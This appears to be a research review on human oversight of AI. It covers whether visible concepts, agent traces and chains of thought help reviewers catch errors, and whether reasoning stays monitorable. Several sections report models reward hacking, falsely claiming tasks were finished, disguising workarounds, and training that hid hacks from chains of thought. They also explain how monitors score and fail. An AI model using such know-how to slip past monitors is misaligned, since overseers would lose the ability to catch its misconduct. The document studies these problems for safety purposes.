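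Of the people who could edit concepts, 36% never did in the email study and 35% never did in the sparrow study. When Bogani and colleagues left these people out, accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for the label alone. Leaving them out made no difference on emails.

The people who chose to edit may have been more careful, and might have done better with any display. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, since the same exclusion would then have raised the email scores too. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because care may help more with an unfamiliar bird than with an ordinary email. A cleaner test would randomly assign some people to a version that requires them to check the concepts.

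People also edited more accurately on sparrows than on emails. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. On emails, they changed 22% and 9%. If ten of the 60 boxes a participant saw were wrong, they would fix about three wrong boxes and change two or three right ones on sparrows, but fix about two and change four or five right ones on emails. Some of the changes to right boxes were probably experiments to see how the label would change. Still, the rates are consistent with people being more accurate on the sparrows they edited (88%, against 79% on the others) but not on the emails they edited (82%, against 83%).

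The simulations by Koh and colleagues replaced concepts with their true values, but real users left at least two-thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged. Even people who edited at least once changed only roughly half of the wrong concepts on sparrows and a third on emails.

Two earlier studies, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), found similar rates of use. In one, 12 dermatology doctors and trainees diagnosed ten skin images with a model that detected 22 clinical concepts. Seven of the 12 used the sliders that changed the concepts. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Only 23 of the 52 who had sliders used them.

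Most of these changes had little effect on the model's answer. Of the 243 changes the blackjack players made, 29 altered the suggested move. The players later reversed 60 of the 243. Furby and colleagues classed about two-thirds of the changes as adjustments rather than corrections, because players moved a slider partway or moved it more than once. People seem to have used the sliders mostly to find out how the model worked. They agreed with the model more often when they could see its concepts, but weren't significantly more accurate.

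Both studies were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Each blackjack group had 13 people, and every group saw the model's suggestions, so the study couldn't measure how much the AI contributed. All the dermatologists could both see the concepts and change them with sliders, so we can't separate the effects of seeing and changing them. Bogani and colleagues add that a slider is a confusing way to correct something either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is a ten.

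### Confident about code with a hidden fault

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, had a fault that made the supplied tests fail in another two, and had a defect that the tests didn't detect in the remaining two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, but they couldn't see its chain of thought. They were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

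Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of them had simply accepted the code. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not show the fault. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues worked out where each of the 43 failures occurred:

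- in 6, the participant relied on the supplied tests alone;
- in 23, they made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code;
- in 5, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the real one;
- in 5, they produced a result that exposed the defect and didn't recognise it;
- in 4, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

An organisation that counted clicks, test runs or questions to the agent would have recorded most of these people as active reviewers. The people who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. The people who fixed a defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which may mean they were reading and thinking.

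Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience with AI agents did no better than those with less.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had really performed. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. More of them recognised the defect when they checked, though they didn't check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Success rates also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% shouldn't be read as a general rate for code review.

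### Reading an agent's trace or plan

Agents leave a trace, a record of their steps and often their reasons, which frequently contains clues to their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them, something in the trace contradicted the agents' mistaken belief before the run failed. In most of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence. These figures are approximate because an AI model did the annotation and people had not yet checked it.

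Such a clue can be very obvious. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Clues in real traces are usually harder to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. In the first study, participants asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The agent gave a wrong answer in ten of 12 completed attempts. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Participants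 noticed this in three of the six cases.

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the second study compared three shorter displays. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed them little besides the process. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

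The third study compared the full trace with and without the checklist, balancing the tasks between the two conditions. Overall accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% without it. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in each condition, and that the small gain came from accepting two more correct answers with the checklist. People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the checklist and 271 without it. But people who missed an error were more confident in their verdict with the checklist, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 without it.

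Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside the requirements may have reassured people. The checklist showed a tick even when the agent had wrongly claimed in its trace to have met a requirement. Participants could also search the web and do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. With 12 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

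Plans don't seem to be a better aid than traces. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study in which involving users in the planning didn't lead them to trust an agent appropriately. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes another experiment, in which seeing the separate steps of a language model's workflow made people more critical but also overloaded them, and the teams performed no better.

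*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to more than it affected their ability to correct those actions. The timing of oversight may matter in the same way, and developers seem to have reached a similar view in practice. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* set limits before the agent starts and plan the work with it, as well as watching it and reviewing its work afterwards.

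### Reading written reasoning

A chain of thought gives readers an argument to follow, which could help them find a mistake or lead them to accept one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with 125 high school graduates. The study used science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most participants couldn't solve themselves. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong.

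| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full chain of thought | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66% | 51% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this. People who read the full chain accepted more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones, so it helped them slightly overall but didn't help them catch errors. Showing both sides seems more promising, but the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted is based on about 100 judgements per group, and the main text includes no significance tests.

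Readers judged the AI's answers less accurately when they said the chain had helped them understand how it reached them. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. When they said the chain hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time.

People do better when someone asks them to look for a flaw, though this depends on the flaw. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one moral judgement about a pictured situation, with a chain of thought that the researchers had either left intact or damaged. Asked whether the reasoning contained an error, people said yes for:

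- 69% of chains with a contradiction;
- 66% of chains with an invented detail;
- 39% of chains with a missing step;
- 16% of chains with no error.

People were worst at detecting missing steps, which were also the most common flaw in the chains that AI models wrote without interference. Confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording.

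The strongest result in favour of written reasoning comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 80 people each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on six. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%. Those who also read its written explanation scored 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. When the AI was wrong, people who read the explanation found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer.

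That is a large gain, but each group had only 20 people. The explanations were short rationales, so the result may not carry over to a reasoning model's 10,000-token chain of thought. Cohen and colleagues also report exactly the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for recovery from the AI's errors. This suggests a copying mistake, so it is unclear whether the recovery result is statistically significant.

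In a separate experiment in which 100 people solved visual puzzles, no addition to the AI's answer significantly improved accuracy. People who read explanations recovered from the AI's errors least often, 16% of the time, though the differences between groups narrowly missed significance. A likely reason for the contrast with the LSAT results is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test the explanation, so the reader can look back and see whether it misstates a premise. To test an explanation of a visual pattern, the reader first has to work out which shapes each phrase refers to.

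Developers might make chains of thought easier to test by changing their form. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model write each step with its own goal, premises and partial result. Users can click on a step to see which earlier steps it depends on. If they correct a step, the model keeps the steps before it and redoes the rest. This is similar to correcting a concept in a concept bottleneck model, except that the model can still ignore or misread the correction. Users rated the design as more useful and easier to use than ordinary chains of thought, but such ratings tracked accuracy badly in the study by Palod and colleagues, so they are weak evidence about whether people would catch more errors.

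### Why confidence and trust are poor measures

To separate the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles, then showed them the AI's answer, and then an explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Seeing the answer raised people's accuracy from 37% to 50% but didn't change their confidence. The explanation or heat map then made them more confident without changing their accuracy.

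This problem is older than language models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in 2021 that making a model easier to understand did not help people notice its large mistakes.

Trust is also hard to interpret. In Park and colleagues' study, people trusted a system mostly when they agreed with its verdict, and those who agreed were less likely to report an error in its reasoning. Furby and colleagues found that people who changed concepts often trusted the model more, sometimes wrongly. Bogani and colleagues found no overall difference in trust between displays, but participants who had edited concepts were less likely than those who saw only the label to say the model could outperform a novice. This may have been sensible, since the model was wrong on a fifth of the items.

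In the coding study, people's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked each piece of code gave some indication of whether they had caught its defect. Those who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a full point higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative. An employer could therefore learn more by asking reviewers whether they checked a case more or less carefully than usual, instead of how sure they are.

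### When visible steps helped

Seeing the steps helped people catch errors most when they could check the steps against something in front of them, such as a photograph of a sparrow or the text of an LSAT question. It helped less when the error involved something that wasn't on the screen, such as a price the agent never found or a refund nobody tested.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when people find the task hard but the concepts easy. Identifying sparrows fits this description, since a novice who can't name the species can still see the stripes. Reviewing code often doesn't, because a person who can't write a function may also be unable to tell whether it handles refunds correctly. Giving that person more to read probably won't help much. Organisations that plan to have junior staff oversee expert-level AI would need steps that those staff can verify independently.

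People also have to act on the steps they see. A third or more of participants ignored the correction tools, even in short experiments where they knew the researchers were testing them. Requiring reviewers to mark each concept as right or wrong before they see the label might help.

A good display would also show what the agent assumed and what it couldn't find. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies asked for this, and some used the list of assumptions to find errors. In the second study, however, people spent almost nine minutes on each answer with the checklist, including thinking aloud, compared with six and a half with either of the other displays. At nine minutes per answer, a reviewer with six productive hours a day could check only 40 answers.

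### Long sessions and rare errors

None of these studies resembles a reviewer's daily work. Participants judged between one and 16 items in most of them, and the AI was often wrong on a fifth to a half of the items. By contrast, fewer than one in 10,000 of OpenAI's sessions set off an alert. Reviewers have less reason to stay suspicious when errors are that rare.

Suspicion may fade quickly after an error. In the coding study, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because the second group had only six people. If the effect is real, these experiments overestimate how well people would do when errors are rare.

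A more realistic experiment would employ reviewers for several weeks. Each might check 200 cases a day, spending a little under two minutes on each case, and an average of one case a day would contain an error. The researchers would randomly assign some reviewers to see only the output and others to see the steps as well. They would record both errors caught and false alarms, and compare results from the first and last hours of the day.

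The experiment would need to show each group about 220 errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one Bogani and colleagues found on wrongly classified emails, from 55% to 68%. Twenty reviewers per group could do this in 11 working days, or about 1,300 hours per group. The actual numbers would be somewhat higher, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. A company that already employs reviewers could run the experiment during their normal work by planting the errors among real cases.

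## Whether written reasoning shows what the model is doing

Even a careful reader with plenty of time can't find the source of a mistake in a chain of thought if the model never wrote it down. Because of how they compute, models sometimes have to write down the reasoning that leads to an answer, but at other times they can leave it out or write an argument that had little to do with the answer.

### Why hard problems push reasoning into the text

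Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Results only move up the stack, so to use a result from the top layer in a lower one, the model has to write a token, which then becomes input for the next one. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and about 40 other researchers, describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory.

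Suppose each layer of a 100-layer model can do one step of a calculation. The model can then do 100 steps in a row before it writes each token. If a problem takes 1,000 steps and each depends on the one before, the model has to write at least nine tokens before its answer. It can do independent steps in parallel, so a problem with many steps doesn't always require writing.

The paper concludes that Transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand it by default. The first claim follows from the Transformer's design, but the second is an observation about today's models, which learn from human writing and mostly use words as people do. A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings, and people would then be unable to understand its chain of thought even on tasks where the model needs it.

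Reviewers hope that the most serious misconduct, such as secretly sabotaging a project for weeks, takes more planning than a model can do without writing it down. Other misconduct, such as claiming to have read a file the model failed to open, takes almost no planning. To catch it, reviewers depend on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

Models have often shown a strong tendency to reveal their plans in their written reasoning. Some that exploited flaws in their training tasks first wrote phrases such as "Let's hack". One likely reason is that developers reward reasoning models for their final answers and try not to train the reasoning itself, so a model gains little by making its reasoning look innocent. When a user asks an ordinary chat model to think step by step, the reasoning it writes is less trustworthy, because the developer has trained everything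 the model writes to look helpful and harmless.

### How the text and the answer can come apart

Suppose a multiple-choice chemistry question comes with a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and the model picks D. The model may have relied on the note and written no reasoning. Or it may have written a chemistry argument for D, even though it would have picked B without the note. The second case is harder for a reviewer, who can at least see in the first case that the reasoning is missing.

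*Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's December 2025 paper, argues that overseers need monitorability rather than complete faithfulness. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's actions, such as whether they are harmful. A chain of thought can reveal a plan to cheat even if it omits most of the computation. Faithfulness also isn't enough by itself, since a monitor that can't read French can't use a perfectly faithful chain written in French. Monitorability is an easier standard to meet, but researchers have to test it separately for each property, because a chain that reliably reveals cheating may reveal nothing about flattery.

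The 2025 joint paper lists four developments that could make chains less informative:

- much more reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, which could let the text drift away from ordinary English;
- rewards or penalties for what the chain itself contains;
- indirect pressure, for example from rewarding pleasant final answers, since the same network writes both the chain and the answer;
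- new model designs that can do more steps without writing.

All four have since come up at real companies or in their research.

### Three kinds of test

To find out how monitorable models are, researchers need cases where they already know what the model did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of three kinds, covering 24 environments.

Intervention tests change one thing and look for its effect. For example, OpenAI gives a model the same question with and without a hint, then asks a monitor whether the hint affected the answer. More realistic versions add a patient's guess at the diagnosis to a list of symptoms, or tell the model which side the user takes in an argument.

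Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. In one, the model has to work out the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three ways to do this, each using a known result from relativity. If the model gets the speed right, it almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find that method in the model's chain of thought.

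Outcome-property tests use tasks where the result shows what happened. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes all the task's tests, the model must have tampered with something. The monitor has to predict whether the model tampered from what it wrote or did.

The score multiplies the true positive rate (another name for recall) by the true negative rate, the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

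score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. OpenAI chose this measure because, unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is. If 1% of cases are bad, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

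The score gives missed problems and false alarms equal weight, which a team of reviewers would not. A monitor that catches 90% of problem sessions and clears 80% of harmless ones scores 0.72, and so does one that catches 80% and clears 90%. But among a million harmless sessions, the first would raise 200,000 false alarms and the second 100,000. OpenAI didn't adjust its monitors for ordinary traffic, where it expects fewer false alarms than in these tests.

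Hints complicate the true positive rate, because a model may pick the hinted answer anyway. In the paper's example, a model that guesses among four options picks the hinted one 25% of the time. When it sees the hint, it follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks that option in

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85%

of cases. The hint raised the rate by 60 points, so the researchers can be sure only that it accounts for 60/85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. A monitor gets full marks for catching influence if it flags at least that share. The true share in this example is 94%, which means that a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full marks. OpenAI recommends using questions where a model would rarely give the hinted answer by itself, because the gap is then small.

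### What the tests found in 2025

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that most of the models tested were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answer, and those that saw all three generally did best.

Longer chains of reasoning were easier to monitor. OpenAI trained a series of models whose training compute varied by a factor of 100, and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Developers could therefore choose to deploy the smaller model, but this would take extra computing and sometimes slightly reduce ability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern, so the size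 of the tax is uncertain.

Reinforcement learning did no lasting damage to monitorability in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined. Monitorability rose early in both and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip partway through one of them. It tended to rise and fall with the length of the chains of thought.

The weakest results came from tasks that take little reasoning. In one test, every tool the model tried to use failed, and the monitor checked the model's chain of thought for signs that it would pretend to have finished the job. Some chains contained no such sign, which fits the argument about necessity, because falsely claiming to have finished a task requires no reasoning. Monitorability was also very low in a test of whether models side with the user when judging real disputes from an online forum.

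OpenAI also checked that its tests would detect uninformative chains. It trained one model with a reward for chains that made the model's later actions hard to predict, and the monitorability score fell sharply. When it penalised only three topics, monitorability fell noticeably in just one of the 13 evaluations. A company that ran only a few tests could easily miss narrow damage to its model's chains.

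All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may read the chains of other OpenAI models more easily than those of competitors. The score measures how much a capable AI system can learn from a chain. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, students accepted as many wrong answers with the full chain as without it. A human reviewer would probably score lower than the monitors, particularly on long chains.

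### Why low control over the chain seemed reassuring

Good scores on these tests may not last if models learn to control what their chains reveal. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described a test of this ability, which the company calls controllability. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about the chain, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. A model that can't follow these instructions probably also can't hide a plan from someone reading its chain.

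The 13 models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often noted in the chain that they were breaking it, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. Testing whether a model can follow an instruction about lowercase letters could overestimate or underestimate its ability to hide a plan.

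The reassurance may also have depended on which models OpenAI tested. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a set of forum posts, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

### GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, the reassuring result no longer held for OpenAI's own models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AISI also found large changes in its own tests before the release.

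| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its chain, OpenAI's test (chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its chain, AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without a chain, AISI's test | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

In the system card's example of this control, OpenAI told the models to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning on a physics problem. An older model, GPT-5.5, spent much of its chain discussing the instruction and then broke it. Astra followed the instruction from the first word and got the right answer. Like earlier models, Astra still has less control over its reasoning as the chain gets longer.

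The last row of the table concerns necessity, or whether Astra has to write out its reasoning to do a task. It gives a problem's difficulty as the number of minutes such problems take people. The more Astra can do without writing, the fewer tasks require it to write. AISI warns that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high, because Astra could have seen some of the problems during training.

Astra scored lower than Sol on the monitorability tests at most chain lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty, that left out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap mostly closed at longer lengths. This is somewhat reassuring because developers can set a model to reason for longer, but at an ordinary setting Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's.

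Astra did worse than Sol in two kinds of test even when its chains were as long. One involved destructive actions. In the other, a patient's guess about their illness shifted Astra's diagnoses, but a doctor reading the chain would find what looked like an independent medical argument and no sign that the patient had suggested the diagnosis. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a reviewer may sometimes learn more from the answer than from the reasoning.

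On impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to write openly that it was getting around a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as an ordinary way to organise code. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment. Deliberate or not, the wording has a similar effect on a monitor, and a person who skims the chain of thought could easily miss the workaround.

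AISI found that Astra's reasoning is generally understandable, but it is more compressed than that of earlier models and contains more phrases with no clear meaning. The public version of the model provides summaries of its reasoning, but AISI found that up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. An outside overseer who relied on the summaries would have had little to check. AISI tested abilities that could help a model avoid monitoring, but made no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall.

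### Whether Astra is safer despite being harder to read

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI defends Astra by saying that it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company adds that most of its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which it told the model to evade them.

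A drop in flags is hard to interpret when the monitor also has less information. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 sessions and its monitor catches 90, while Astra misbehaves in 75 and its monitor catches 45. Astra gets half as many flags as Sol, but three times as many of its cases are missed, 30 rather than 10. These rates are invented, and the real ones may be much better. Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's in OpenAI's tests, which counts in its favour. But monitors with access to everything, like those OpenAI uses in production, still scored lower on Astra at most lengths.

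The best evidence that chains of thought are still useful comes from hard tasks. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a difficult task requires inside ordinary text about something else. If it cannot, a monitor still has a good chance of catching misconduct that takes long planning. But fewer tasks now require models to write out their reasoning.

People also disagree about why Astra changed. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes a debate in which some participants had written the 2025 warning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the joint paper, which asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns this into a report to the European Commission's AI Office. Pachocki has also warned against a race towards models that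 nobody can monitor.

Korbak, who was then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in design or direct pressure on the chain of thought. Others suspect the design. According to press reports, Astra is a looped Transformer, which can pass a token through some of its layers more than once. In the 100-layer example, going through the stack twice would allow 200 steps before the model had to write anything. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) argues that such designs add to the effect of better training.

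The cause matters because a company could abandon a design but is unlikely to stop making its models more capable. The increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes between two models is large enough to suggest that general progress was not the only cause, unless the leaked test problems explain much of it.

### What OpenAI expects of more capable models

OpenAI's own study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), appeared in November. It reports how several stages of development affect how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control one.

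How much a model can do without writing out its reasoning depends partly on its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text after its initial training. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Models with lower perplexity predict text better, and they could do more without writing out their reasoning. Some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

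This seems to contradict the March result, in which reinforcement learning reduced control, but that result came from a small open model trained on mathematics. A large model trained on many kinds of task may respond differently. Relying on reinforcement learning to keep control low would be unwise.

Pachocki calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models "will become harder to monitor through their CoT [chain of thought]" as developers build more intelligent systems. This conclusion is somewhat more credible because OpenAI relies on reading chains of thought and would prefer the opposite result. But it is still a prediction from indirect measures. A model that can work without a chain of thought won't necessarily do so when it misbehaves, and a model that can follow instructions about its chain of thought may never use that ability to hide anything.

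Perplexity is a difficult cause to address because lowering it is the main purpose of a model's initial training. draganover proposes that every leading developer publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of problem they can solve without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done. If the relationship is steady, a company could estimate how much its next model will be able to do without written reasoning before the model's training is finished.

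### What happens when training touches the chain

When monitors find bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, the obvious response is to penalise the model for them. In October Google described a case where this happened by accident. In a small training run, not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by making a test pass when the program still doesn't work.

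Cheng quotes results from the safety document for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's chains of thought, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the chain of thought didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the run began with 1,000 hacks and the number grew by 26%, the number not mentioned in the written reasoning would have risen from 112 to about 459. Anyone who relied on that reasoning to judge the model would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

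In a similar run where the penalty didn't depend on the chain, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so applying the penalty to the chain probably caused the change. The effect came from one small run, so its size may not carry over to larger models, but its direction matches the warning in the 2025 joint paper.

Accidents of this kind don't always do visible harm. OpenAI also found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some of its released models, but it investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have made them much harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an AI safety group outside the company, estimated in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. How much grading damages a chain of thought probably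 depends on how strong the pressure is and how often the penalised content comes up in training.

Some pressure on chains of thought is difficult to avoid, even for a careful company. Suppose developers use a monitor to find loopholes in training tasks and then fix them. They don't penalize any individual model for its chain, but over many training runs they may end up keeping the models whose loopholes the monitor missed. Showing chains to users can have a similar effect, because it gives a company legal and reputational reasons to make them look good. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* therefore doesn't recommend for or against publishing chains. It also doesn't call for developers to promise never to train on them, because correcting a model's reasoning directly might sometimes improve safety enough to outweigh the loss of monitorability.

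### Rewarding chains that are informative

Training can also make chains more useful. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain is informative about its output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much reading the chain reduces uncertainty about what the model will do:

information = uncertainty before reading − uncertainty after reading

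If a model is equally likely to refuse a request or comply, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the chain of thought makes the reader 90% sure which it will do, about 0.47 bits remain, so the chain supplied about 0.53 bits of information. A vague chain supplies almost none. Measuring chains this way requires no labelled examples of bad behaviour. It also uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one.

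Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose chains researchers had made less informative, one by shortening the chains, one by training the model against a monitor, and one by training it on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged chains, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the chain influenced the final answer more.

This is the most hopeful recent evidence, since it suggests that a decline like Astra's may be partly reversible. But a reader can learn a lot about an answer from a chain without learning what led to it. In the chemistry example, someone who reads a polished argument for D can be almost certain that the model will answer D, even if the argument never mentions the professor. The method should therefore help more with predicting harmful actions than with discovering hidden influences. Restoring a chain that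 researchers have deliberately damaged may also be easier than preventing a decline that comes with greater capability.

AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) gives a broader and gloomier view. It draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities, as well as a literature review and AISI's own analysis. It covers three jobs that depend on being able to tell what a model is doing: auditing it before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. According to AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the report examined how well current oversight would work as models become more capable, and how it might deteriorate.

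Interviews can't show how fast monitorability is falling, and experts who read the same papers may share the same mistakes. Interviews are better at revealing problems that no benchmark covers yet. More informative chains of thought would help with all three jobs, but they wouldn't help much if the work became too hard for people to follow, or if a model behaved differently because it recognised an audit. The report came out four months before Astra, when its concern rested only on expert opinion. The test results that AISI published in December also support that concern.

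### Results that would settle whether readable reasoning lasts

The most important measurement would compare what serious misconduct requires with what models can do without written reasoning. AISI's test measures only the latter, and only for competition mathematics. Researchers could build realistic tasks that involve harmful plans of different lengths, and find the length at which each new model fails without written reasoning. If that length stays well below that of dangerous plans for several generations, models will still have to write out their reasoning for such plans where overseers can read it. Another increase like the one from Sol to Astra would take the mathematics figure to more than four hours. Testing models on problems they could not have seen in training would show how much of the last increase was real.

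A developer could settle the dispute over causes by training two models, one with a looped design and one without, on the same data until they predict text equally well. If only the looped model can do much more without writing out its reasoning, companies could preserve readable reasoning by agreeing not to use looped designs. If both models can, the decline in readable reasoning comes with capability, and companies would have to counteract it through training or accept it.

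Bakker and Anwar's method needs a harder test. A developer could apply it to a large model, continue with ordinary reinforcement learning, and then check whether the chain reveals the answer and also influences such as hints and patients' guesses. The developer would also have to report any loss of ability. If the gains lasted and the model lost little ability, that would be strong evidence against the view that reasoning must become harder to read as models improve.

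Unprompted misconduct would be a more convincing test than misconduct the model was instructed to commit. Whenever people discover an incident by other means, such as a complaint or a damaged file, the developer could check the model's written reasoning and record whether it contained a warning. The share of incidents with a warning would directly estimate how often the reasoning reveals real trouble, and a fall in that share from one model to the next would be strong evidence that the reasoning had become less revealing.

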